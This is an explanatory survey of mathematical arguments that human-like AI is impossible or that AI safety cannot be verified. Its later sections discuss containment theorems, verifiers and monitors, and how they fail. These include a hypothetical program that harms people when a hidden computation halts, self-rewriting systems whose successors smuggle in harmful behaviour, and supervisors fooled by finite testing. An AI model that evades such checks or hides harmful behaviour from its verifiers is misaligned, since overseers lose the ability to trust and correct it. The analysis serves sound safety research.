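Some more recent skeptics of human-level AI accept that a program could in principle do whatever a human mind does. They argue that nobody could find this program, either because learning it from data would take far too long or because finding it would require mathematical models that nobody can construct.

### The Ingenia theorem

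Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, set out to prove that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. In complexity theory this means that no method can do it in polynomial time, so the cost soon becomes astronomical as the problem grows. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. They call Dr. Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning:

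- A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is a string of m bits. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, a smaller set B_s contains the ones that people might show in situation s.
- Dr. Ingenia can draw samples, each a situation paired with a behaviour, from a distribution D, and has room for a program of length at most K.
- The task is to find a program A of that length whose behaviour in a random situation belongs to B_s with probability at least |B_s|/|B| + ε(n). The learning method needs to succeed only with probability δ(n).

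Picking behaviours at random would score |B_s|/|B|, so the program only has to beat chance by ε(n). Both ε and δ can be small, as long as neither shrinks faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For example, if one of four possible behaviours is human-like, n is 100 and ε(n) is 1/n, guessing scores 25% and the program needs only 26%. Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar this low on purpose, reasoning that if even this is intractable, building real human-like AI must be harder still.

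Their proof reduces another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, to AI-by-Learning. An instance of Perfect-vs-Chance consists of a way to sample n-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, a number k, and a promise that one of these is true:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of length at most k always predicts the label.
- **Chance:** no program of length at most k, however slow, predicts the label with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The extra term soon becomes negligible as n grows.

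The problem is to say which. It looks easy, because the two cases are so far apart, but it is intractable by a 2022 result of the complexity theorist Shuichi Hirahara. (Like most such results, this one depends on an unproved but widely believed assumption, here that no fast randomised program can solve every problem in NP.) Now suppose that some fast learning method solves AI-by-Learning. One could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

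1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method many times on samples, which yields many candidate programs.
3. Test every candidate on fresh samples and keep the best.
4. If the best candidate clearly beats 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case, a good program exists, so the learning method has a reasonable probability of finding one that beats guessing, and enough runs will almost certainly produce one. In the chance case, no program of the permitted length can beat guessing by a noticeable margin. The procedure therefore distinguishes the two cases quickly and almost always correctly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So no fast method solves AI-by-Learning, a result that van Rooij and colleagues call the Ingenia theorem.

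They concluded from it that any AI system built in the next few decades would be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however much it improved. They said the same of systems that model a single broad capacity, such as language, reasoning or perception. They also wrote that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like is not testing it critically enough.

### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

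Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that this argument uses the letter D for two different things. In Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, the learning method receives data from an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on such data, in which case the procedure above does not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and no contradiction follows.

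The appendix to the original paper avoids this problem by assuming a learning method that works for any D. The proof is then valid, but it is about a method that can learn any efficiently computable pattern from examples. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that such a method probably doesn't exist. The Ingenia theorem therefore shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but its headline claim is that they all fail on one particular distribution, human behaviour. This is the same swap of quantifiers that causes trouble with the halting problem.

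Guerzhoy also tested the proof by replacing "human behaviour" throughout with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step still follows, so the proof would also establish that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. Guerzhoy gave a second example to address the possible objection that the networks had solved an intractable problem by luck. By the same reasoning, it would be intractable to learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is plainly easy.

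Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey a grammar. Learning methods succeed when their built-in leanings, called inductive biases, suit the structure of the data. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to natural images. Nobody knows whether some method has the right biases for learning human behaviour in general, but the theorem does not rule out such a method.

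Van Rooij and colleagues made the task easier than the real one by giving Dr. Ingenia perfect data and asking for so little, so they believed that they had derived a lower bound on the real task's difficulty. But they also made the task harder, perhaps vastly harder, by requiring the method to work for every distribution that an efficient program can sample from.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes nearly arbitrary computations, because people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. Some algorithms, such as good encryption, scramble their input so thoroughly that examples reveal nothing useful. Guerzhoy answers that the data might include the intermediate steps that people write down, which would make learning easier. If the data leaves out a secret key, nobody should expect a machine to predict the encrypted message. People also learn these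 algorithms by following instructions rather than from examples of inputs and outputs, and a universal machine can follow instructions too.

How hard something is to learn often depends heavily on which data is allowed. Blanc, Koch and colleagues proved that one learning task needs exponentially many examples if the data may come from any distribution, but takes only polynomial time if the data comes from a distribution that is feasible to sample. The Ingenia theorem already considers only such distributions, so this result does not refute it. But the result does show that restricting the data can make an infeasible task feasible, and human behaviour has much more structure than this restriction requires.

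In 2026, *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's reply. Guerzhoy acknowledges that the reply does not prove that machines can learn to behave like humans. In a workshop paper that year, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) went further and used complexity theory to argue against the sceptics. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, he argued, then either P equals NP, which few experts believe, or an exponentially unlikely event has happened.

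This argument has a gap similar to the one he found in the Ingenia theorem. A problem can be intractable in general but have manageable instances, and evolution only had to solve one instance. Evolution also had billions of years and did not work by imitating samples of human behaviour. Its success is therefore good evidence that no natural law prevents language users from arising, but little evidence of how hard it would be to train one.

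Even a correct proof about AI-by-Learning would concern imitation of humans rather than ability. The best chess programs beat every human player, but they often choose moves that no human would play, so they would do badly on a test of human-likeness.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) that no program will ever reproduce what human intelligence does. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend this thesis against critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that computers can only run algorithms, and that algorithms implement mathematical models. In their view, human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Complex systems, as they define them, evolve, exchange energy with their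 environment and depend on context, and they argue that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes.

They are materialists, and they accept that a computer might be able to simulate a complex system if someone knew its equations and starting state. They argue that nobody can obtain these for a brain, which has roughly 10^26 interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. They do not claim that the brain is uncomputable, so their position is very different from the Lucas–Penrose argument that no program could match the mind even in principle.

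The formal part of the argument depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average along one long run equals the average over all possible runs. Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose. One win and one loss multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so it shrinks by about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

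The two averages soon differ greatly. If many players start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their expected wealth is about $13,000, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 50 cents left. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average, so it is a very poor prediction of what will happen to a typical player.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training makes a model's average error small on a sample of data. Statistical theory guarantees that the error will also be small on new data, but only if the new data comes from the same distribution. If the world keeps changing in ways that past data does not reveal, the guarantee no longer holds. They hold that human behaviour and its surroundings always change in this way, so no training sample can be adequate.

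*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) describes experiments in which models that were perfect on new examples from the training distribution dropped to chance level on examples from another distribution. But even without a guarantee of success, a model may still do well on new kinds of data if they share enough structure with the training data.

The gamble also shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model, since a few lines of algebra describe it completely and give both averages. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems and say that those systems lack its regularity. That may be true, but then non-ergodicity alone does not make modelling impossible, and the argument still depends on their separate claim that nobody can find good enough models of complex systems.

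Proponents of these arguments have a stronger case when they criticise a common inference from the universal approximation theorems. The theorems show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Some people infer that a network can represent intelligent behaviour. That may be true, but the theorems do not show that training on a finite amount of data would find the right network.

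### Whether a machine needs a full model

Even if nobody can fully model a human brain, it does not follow that nobody can build a machine with equal abilities. Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, raises several objections to this inference in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of the book.

Rapaport notes that "cannot" could mean either that no mathematical methods for modelling complex systems are known or that none could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith make the stronger claim and compare it to the impossibility of solving the halting problem. But Turing-style results come with a proof, and their book offers none. They survey existing methods, find each inadequate, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport points out that people before Newton and Leibniz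 could have argued just as well that nobody would ever have a mathematics of motion.

He also questions whether the model has to be complete. A program can simulate an ability by producing the right outputs for its inputs, without copying the process that produces them in a person. For example, a machine can sort a list correctly without using a clerk's method. Human abilities also vary, so a machine would only have to perform within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers have never met that standard. A car that causes fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough for most purposes.

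People do not have full models of the world either. Rapaport quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that all thinking has to ignore most details of a situation, because anyone who attended to everything would be unable to act. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If so, at least one physical system copes with a complex world using partial knowledge, and Landgrebe and Smith would need to explain why only an organism can do this.

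Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, suggests that a learning system can get by with less than a full model by working with probabilities it can compute, even if the data come from a source far too complex to calculate. For example, a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is useful although nobody can follow every molecule of air.

Landgrebe and Smith now describe large language models as partial models of complex systems, and accept that they get most syntax right. Nobody wrote down equations for English to build these models. According to Rapaport's review, the book argued that no one could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Language models still make mistakes in conversation, as people do, but they do much better than this argument would lead anyone to expect.

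### Benchmarks and the results of 2026

Landgrebe and Smith expect their opponents to point to rising scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They reply that many scores are unreliable, and they have good evidence. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks taken from public software projects, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after examining 138 tasks that a strong model could not solve consistently and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The company also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions, probably because those solutions were in their training data.

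Models that have seen the answers get higher scores than they deserve, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which would make models look worse than they are. Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that includes private code. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, compared with over 70% on the older benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn that the newer tasks are also longer and harder, so leaked answers explain only part of the difference.

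Some commercial models could guess answer options that testers had hidden. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tried out many versions of a model and published only the best result. These cases fit Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks do not prove their thesis, but they make the testable prediction that machines will fail on sequences of words and symbols that are absent from their training material. The AI results in mathematics of 2026 count heavily against this. When Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, no earlier proof could have leaked into the training material, because nobody had found one.

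Landgrebe and Smith could respond that mathematics has fixed rules and that their argument concerns open-ended environments. Forecasting is a better test of that, because its questions are about politics, economics and other complex systems, and forecasters reply before the answers exist. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Forecasting is only one skill, but their argument implies that a machine trained on past data should be hopeless at this kind of task.

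### The proof that language models must hallucinate

Another impossibility argument concerns mistakes. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, used a version of the self-referring argument behind the halting theorem to prove that every language model must sometimes give a wrong answer. They treat a model as a program that returns an answer to every question, and assume that each question has exactly one right answer. A hallucination is any answer that differs from the right one. The proof goes roughly like this:

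1. Let a program list some collection of models as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and list all possible questions as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on.
2. Define the right answer to q₁ as something other than what h₁ answers, for example the answer of h₁ with an extra letter at the end. Define the right answer to q₂ as something other than what h₂ answers, and continue in this way.
3. Each model on the list is now wrong about at least one question.

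A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often. If the right answer to each question qᵢ is defined to differ from the answers of models h₁ to hᵢ, then h₁ is wrong about every question, h₂ is wrong about every question from q₂ onwards, and so on.

The proof is valid, but it defines the "right answers" by the models' outputs, and only after someone has chosen the list of models. These answers have nothing to do with history or medicine. If the truth is fixed in advance, a program may get everything right. For example, a short program can correctly add any two whole numbers, given enough memory. A program that isn't on the list can easily produce even the proof's artificial answers, by running the relevant model and adding a letter to its output.

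The argument also does not depend on any feature of language models. It applies equally to a search engine, a pocket calculator or a clerk who follows written rules, and to people in general if some program matches the human mind. So it gives no reason to think that language models are less reliable than any other source of answers.

The halting problem leads to a similar result without an invented truth, since no program answers every question about halting correctly. But a program can avoid error by sometimes saying "I don't know", like the termination tool described earlier. The proof counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless it is the right answer, though few people would call it one. The theorem therefore rules out a machine that answers every possible question correctly, but not one that never states a falsehood. It also gives no estimate of how often real models will be wrong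 about ordinary matters.

### Worst-case hardness and practical ability

A more general argument also uses complexity theory to claim that AI will never be much more capable than people. Many useful tasks, such as planning and scheduling, are NP-hard or worse, so the computing time needed to solve them exactly seems to grow extremely fast with their size. A machine with far more computing power than people would then be able to solve only slightly larger problems, and would gain only slightly from doing so. The essayist Gwern collected versions of this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and disputed nearly every step.

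A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have instances that people can solve, which some of these arguments overlook. The travelling salesman problem, a standard NP-hard problem, asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. People have found provably shortest tours of up to 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route within 0.0474% of the best possible length, which is close enough for a delivery company. People can also use methods that are occasionally wrong, specialise in the cases that actually come up, or change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot with poor vision to follow.

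Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, so two agents may face the same steep growth in running time even if one is a million times faster. Go, generalised to boards of any size, is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE for both people and machines, yet machines have become much better than people at the game. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, notes that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP-hard problems efficiently, since they would only need imperfect methods that are better than ours.

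Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak chess rating of about 2882 with Komodo, a 2016 program rated 3358. The standard formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If there were no draws and the program won 94% of games, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. This match figure is only a rough illustration, because many games between strong players are draws, which the formula counts as half a win. An investor who beats the market by 1% every year, or a company that ships goods slightly more cheaply than its rivals, can also gain a great deal over time.

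The writer Ramez Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grew with the square of that intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself, which would produce an equally intelligent successor. Copying is also an advantage in itself, because a human Go champion takes many years to train, while a Go program can run on as many computers as its owner can afford.

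These points undermine the claim that complexity theory keeps AI close to human level, but they do not show that AI will go far beyond it. Approximation does not always help. In the travelling salesman problem, if the distances between cities can be any numbers, even guaranteeing a tour no more than a thousand times as long as the shortest is NP-hard. Real maps are easier because a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route. Landgrebe and Smith argue in their book that approximate models of complex systems are bound to fail because their errors grow exponentially. This is too strong as a general rule, but exponential error growth is a real obstacle for long-range weather forecasts, where even a large increase in computing power may add only a few days. Small advantages also matter most in contests where the winner takes everything, which much of life is not.

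Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed, is more optimistic about the limits. He argues that hard problems are common enough outside mathematics that AI systems will probably be constrained by them, as people are. His example is cryptography, a barrier that serious people do not expect strong AI to remove. It is a better example than the travelling salesman problem because cryptographers try to design systems in which nearly every instance is hard, whereas an NP-hardness proof guarantees only that some instances are.

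Nobody has proved that the public-key encryption in everyday use is hard to break. Engineers trust it because many experts have tried to break it and failed. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The discoveries do not make NP-hard problems easy, but they show that a problem human experts have failed to solve for years can be easier than the experts thought.

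## Proofs that AI safety cannot be verified in general

Other writers accept that AI systems may become far more capable than people, and use the same theorems to argue that nobody could prove such systems safe. Several of them offer valid proofs. Their arguments usually go wrong later, when they apply a result about all possible programs to the AI systems that companies build.

### The containment theorem

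Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, gave the best-known argument of this kind. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they take a superintelligence to be a machine smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. They model it as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. Containing it takes two functions:

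- **Harm(R, D)** determines whether running R on D would harm humans.
- **Control(R, D)** blocks the run if it would, and allows the run if it would not.

They assume, generously, that someone has managed to state in a precise programming language what counts as harm. They then describe a program called HaltHarm, whose input is a Turing machine T together with an input I for that machine. HaltHarm does two things:

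1. It runs T on I.
2. It runs HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.

The first stage cannot hurt anyone, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I. If Harm always gave the right answer, applying it to HaltHarm would reveal whether any given machine halts on any given input. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no program computes Harm correctly for every R and D. The proof of Rice's theorem uses the same construction, but here the second stage is an attack on humanity.

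The result so far is about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program can simulate a universal Turing machine, that its possible inputs include everything a universal machine can run, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They think this is unavoidable if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, since such machines will have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as their input. They conclude that containment is incomputable. The theorem about Harm is proved, but this conclusion also depends on the assumption, which is a choice about how to model a superintelligence.

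They also conclude from Rice's theorem that people may not even know when superintelligence has arrived, because no program can decide whether a machine displays it. This swaps the quantifiers again, because the theorem only rules out a program that can sort all possible programs into intelligent and unintelligent ones. Anyone can still test one particular machine by giving it a thousand hard problems and counting how many it solves.

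To convey how hard containment would be in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues compare it with the search for busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually halts, and leaves more symbols on the tape than any other halting machine with the same number of states. When they wrote, nobody knew the champion for five states. A machine found in 1989 held the record, leaving 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 other machines seemed to run forever and nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof, confirming that the 1989 machine was the champion. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people can still solve the problem for a given number of states, even though no single method works for every number. They explain that undecidability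 here means that the methods have to become more complex without limit as the number of states grows.

### A controller that may refuse harmless runs

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". The proof depends on that last clause, because without it a controller that blocks every run would count as containment. Such a controller is easy to program and prevents all harm, but it also blocks harmless runs.

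A more useful controller might spend an hour looking for a proof that a run is harmless, and allow the run only if it finds one. This verifier is sound and always stops, and no theorem rules it out. Like any tester for an undecidable problem, it must fail on infinitely many inputs, and it fails by blocking harmless runs.

Blocking a harmless run matters only if the run would have been useful. The harmless runs of HaltHarm are those in which T never halts. In these runs the program computes forever and achieves nothing, so nothing is lost by blocking them. A modified program could answer users' questions while simulating T in the background one step at a time, and attack people if T ever halts. The harmless programs of this kind are useful, and a sound controller must block some of them. But a useful system does not need such a background task, and a developer whose program was blocked could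 remove it.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions exist, but say that even the best will have a small, positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. They conclude that mathematics limits people's ability to use one AI to guarantee that another carries no catastrophic risk. They proved that no such guarantor can be exact for all programs. A guarantor that approves only systems it can prove safe remains possible. Its errors would all be false alarms, so it would never approve a harmful system.

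The theorem also concerns predictions made before a run starts. In the example, harm comes from one labelled operation, so a monitor could stop every harmful run of HaltHarm when it reached HarmHumans(), without interrupting any harmless run. Real harmful actions aren't labelled, and many are harmful only through their later consequences. This makes recognising harm a serious difficulty, but it is separate from the theorem because Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that harm could be recognised. The proof also assumes a kind of perfect containment, in which T can run any computation without affecting the outside world.

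### Particular programs and arbitrary inputs

The press covered the theorem widely, often as a proof that complex AI could never be made safe. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge objected the next month. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers study particular programs, and that Rice's theorem does not stop them from verifying these. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

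This answer is correct but incomplete, because HaltHarm is itself a particular program. In the proof, R is always HaltHarm and only the input varies. So even for one fixed, fully understood program, there may be no general way to tell which inputs lead to harm. The same is true of any fixed universal program that can act on its results.

Verification tries to establish that a fixed program is safe on every input. A verifier could easily prove that HaltHarm is not, since some machines halt, but the question of which inputs are safe is undecidable. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect filter that would let a dangerous universal program run on exactly its harmless inputs. It does not prevent anyone from recognising that the program is dangerous and refusing to run it.

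CSER's better response to this is its other point, that developers could build an AI system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Even a system that surpassed people at everything they routinely do would not need to execute them, because the problems people care about are not arbitrary, and a sensible system would choose subroutines that are likely to finish and to help.

Many AI agents now write programs and run them, so developers have not taken this advice literally, but they have less restrictive options. If HaltHarm may simulate T for at most a million steps, a verifier can find out whether HaltHarm will do harm by running those steps in isolation. A system can also run any program safely if the programs it runs have no access to anything dangerous. For example, an interpreter that can only write text into a window will never delete a file, whichever program it runs. Simulating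 a universal machine therefore makes safety undecidable only if the result of the simulation controls a harmful action.

Alfonseca et al. and CSER both quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. It follows that no procedure can predict, for every set of instructions, whether a person who follows them will do harm. CSER observes that this does not make people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for what they do. It also accepts that complex programs may have unforeseen consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk. Its reply refutes only the claim that computability theory makes prediction impossible.

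### Real computers are finite

Another objection is that undecidability needs unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Halting is decidable for a deterministic machine with fixed memory and no outside input. If the machine's entire state fits in M bits, it must halt or repeat a state within 2^M steps, so running it for that many steps shows whether it ever halts.

This decision procedure is correct but too slow to be practical. A machine with 100 bits of memory, enough to store about a dozen letters, can take around 10^30 steps before it repeats a state, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

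Counting inputs leads to the same problem. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, or about 10^4699. Someone testing a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27. Many current models accept prompts far longer than 1,000 tokens.

The undecidability theorem therefore doesn't apply to machines with finite memory, but deciding whether they halt can still be difficult. No algorithm can solve every case of an undecidable problem, whereas a very large finite problem may have structure that makes enumeration unnecessary. If the 100-bit machine is a simple counter that adds one at each step and stops when it reaches its maximum, a short proof shows that it halts. Other machines may have no such shortcut. Deciding whether an arbitrary machine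 with M bits of memory halts is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

Undecidability also returns if the guarantee must cover computers of every size. Suppose HaltHarm runs on a computer with M bits of memory and crashes harmlessly if it runs out. If T halts on I, it uses a finite amount of memory, so HaltHarm does harm on every large enough computer. HaltHarm is therefore safe for every M exactly when T never halts on I, which no program can decide in general. But a company that wants to certify a system for the computers it owns doesn't need a guarantee for every M.

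### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that language models with a limited input length and finite numerical precision are not strictly Turing-complete, so Rice's theorem does not apply to them. The argument therefore combines computability with complexity theory. An AI system is a function with parameters, the numbers set during training. An alignment objective gives each system a score from 0 to 1, and a system is aligned if it scores at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen tolerance. A verifier receives a system and returns "aligned" or "unaligned". Agarwal wants it to be sound, complete and tractable, meaning that it runs in time polynomial in the number of parameters. The paper's main claim is that a verifier can have any two of these properties, but not all three.

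Two barriers are supposed to produce the trilemma. The semantic barrier consists of known results. Verification is undecidable for Turing-complete systems, and it is NP-hard for ordinary neural networks. The statistical barrier is about evidence, and the argument for it runs:

1. A tractable verifier can query the system on only finitely many inputs.
2. For any finite set of inputs, there are an aligned system and a misaligned one that give the same outputs on all of them.
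3. The verifier must give these two systems the same verdict. If it passes both, it is unsound. If it rejects both, it is incomplete.

Agarwal illustrates this with a very small "AI system" that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, that is, if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 cannot tell them apart. More generally, n queries leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems falls in the middle of that gap, a sound tester must reject aligned systems across a range of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

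But a verifier that can read the parameters does not need queries. It can compare θ with 0.05 directly, which makes it sound, complete and almost instantaneous. Even a tester who can only make queries does far better than the bound suggests if they know that the boundary is at 0.05, because they can try that input first. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, θ is at least 0.05, so the tester wrongly rejects an aligned system only when θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's bound relies on the boundary being placed after the tester has chosen the queries, but a verifier normally knows the specification before it starts.

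The second step of the argument, which covers larger systems, also assumes without saying so that the verifier can only observe outputs. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and the time it may take depends on the number of parameters. Two systems that agree on every tested input still have different parameters, and a verifier that reads these may be able to tell which system is aligned.

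Proving that the barrier also holds for verifiers that read a network's parameters would prove that P and NP are different, which nobody has managed to do. Checking that an ordinary neural network keeps its output within certain bounds is a coNP problem, since one bad input is enough to refute the claim. If P equalled NP, some fast program could therefore read the parameters of any such network and always give the right verdict. Agarwal states that the statistical barrier would remain even if P equalled NP, but that is true only if the verifier is restricted to queries.

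The trilemma still holds because the semantic barrier is enough to establish it. If P ≠ NP, no tractable verifier is both sound and complete for all neural networks. This is a worst-case hardness result, and the threshold example shows that it does not extend to every class of systems or every alignment property.

Agarwal also ran an experiment with a verifier that reads the network's parameters. Agarwal trained a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The verifier used interval bound propagation, which starts from a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain the output. It certified squares covering up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. Each successful calculation covered infinitely many inputs, which no amount of querying could have done.

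The failures are weak evidence of any fundamental barrier. The network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so it may break the rule somewhere in the region, in which case it should not be certified. An exact answer is also easy to compute for a network this small. Each hidden unit changes its behaviour along one line, and 32 lines cut the plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so checking the corners of the pieces would show whether it breaks the rule anywhere in the region.

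The statistical barrier does hold for people who can only send a model inputs and look at its outputs, such as outside auditors without access to its parameters. If they know nothing else about the model, no finite number of tests can prove that it never misbehaves. Agarwal applies this to published safety claims. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content, but the company measured this on its own test set, and the result put no bound on the model's behaviour on other inputs. Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which of the three properties it gives up, which inputs and what error rate the remaining guarantee covers, and what the guarantee does not cover. This is good advice whether or not the statistical barrier holds in general.

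### Systems that rewrite themselves

A safety certificate for a program may be of little use if the program can change itself. Suppose a fixed rule turns each program's text into the text of its successor, and programs that compute the same thing always have successors that compute the same thing. Say a program keeps its status if it and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. Keeping status is then a semantic property. If some programs have this property and others lack it, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it keeps its status.

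Even when no algorithm can decide in general whether a change preserves a program's safety status, it may be possible to decide this for programs already known to be safe. For example, let "safe" mean that a program stops on every input, and take a rule that changes every program so that it runs forever on all inputs except 0. Every changed program is unsafe, so a program keeps its status exactly when it was unsafe to begin with, which is undecidable. But a program known to be safe will always become unsafe under this rule. The undecidability comes entirely from not knowing whether the original program was safe.

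Other rules do make it undecidable whether a safe program will have safe successors. For example, a harmless program could carry the description of a Turing machine and an input as unused data, and the rule could give it a successor that runs the machine on that input and then attacks people. The successor is harmless only if the machine never halts, and no test can determine that in general.

Developers can choose a better rule, however. A system might adopt a successor only if a proof checker accepts a proof that the successor is safe and follows the same rule. If the axioms behind these proofs are true, every later version is then safe. Like other sound verifiers, the system will reject some good changes because it cannot find a proof. It also has to finish the check before running a new version, or that version will act without a certificate. By Gödel's second theorem, the system cannot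 use its axioms to prove that they are consistent, so developers need some other reason to trust them.

Some researchers hope to have AI systems supervise other AI systems. One objection is that only a supervisor at least as capable as the system it watches could verify it. That supervisor would then need its own supervisor, and so on. However many supervisors were added, nothing would verify the last one.

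The first step is the weak one. A supervisor that sees only a finite sample of behaviour can be fooled, for the reason Agarwal gives, but a supervisor may also be able to read the program or demand a proof, and a proof checker is far simpler than the systems that search for proofs. The top supervisor could be a short program that never rewrites itself. People would still have to trust that program without a further supervisor, and some authors consider this alone a fatal problem.

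### The demand for complete certainty

*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) argues that a proof is only as trustworthy as whoever or whatever checked it. The checker might contain an error, so it needs checking too, and so does whatever checks it. The chain usually ends with a single human being, whose inner workings nobody can verify. Hardware can also fail, and some proofs are too long for people to read, such as a 200-terabyte computer-generated proof from 2016. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking can raise the probability that a proof is correct but can never bring it to 100%.

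This informal argument about human fallibility does not depend on any theorem about computation. It is correct, but it applies to everything people believe, including the proofs of Gödel's and Turing's theorems. Yampolskiy acknowledges that his own paper is not guaranteed to be right, "but probably is", and he expects probabilistic verification to provide as much assurance as people are willing to pay for. Probabilistic assurance has always been sufficient for bridges and aircraft controllers.

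He goes further for AI, arguing that it cannot be verified because it can serve as a verifier, and verifiers cannot be verified. But being usable as a verifier does not make something harder to check. The regress shows at most that AI, like arithmetic, cannot be verified beyond all possible doubt, and this does not prevent anyone from obtaining strong evidence.

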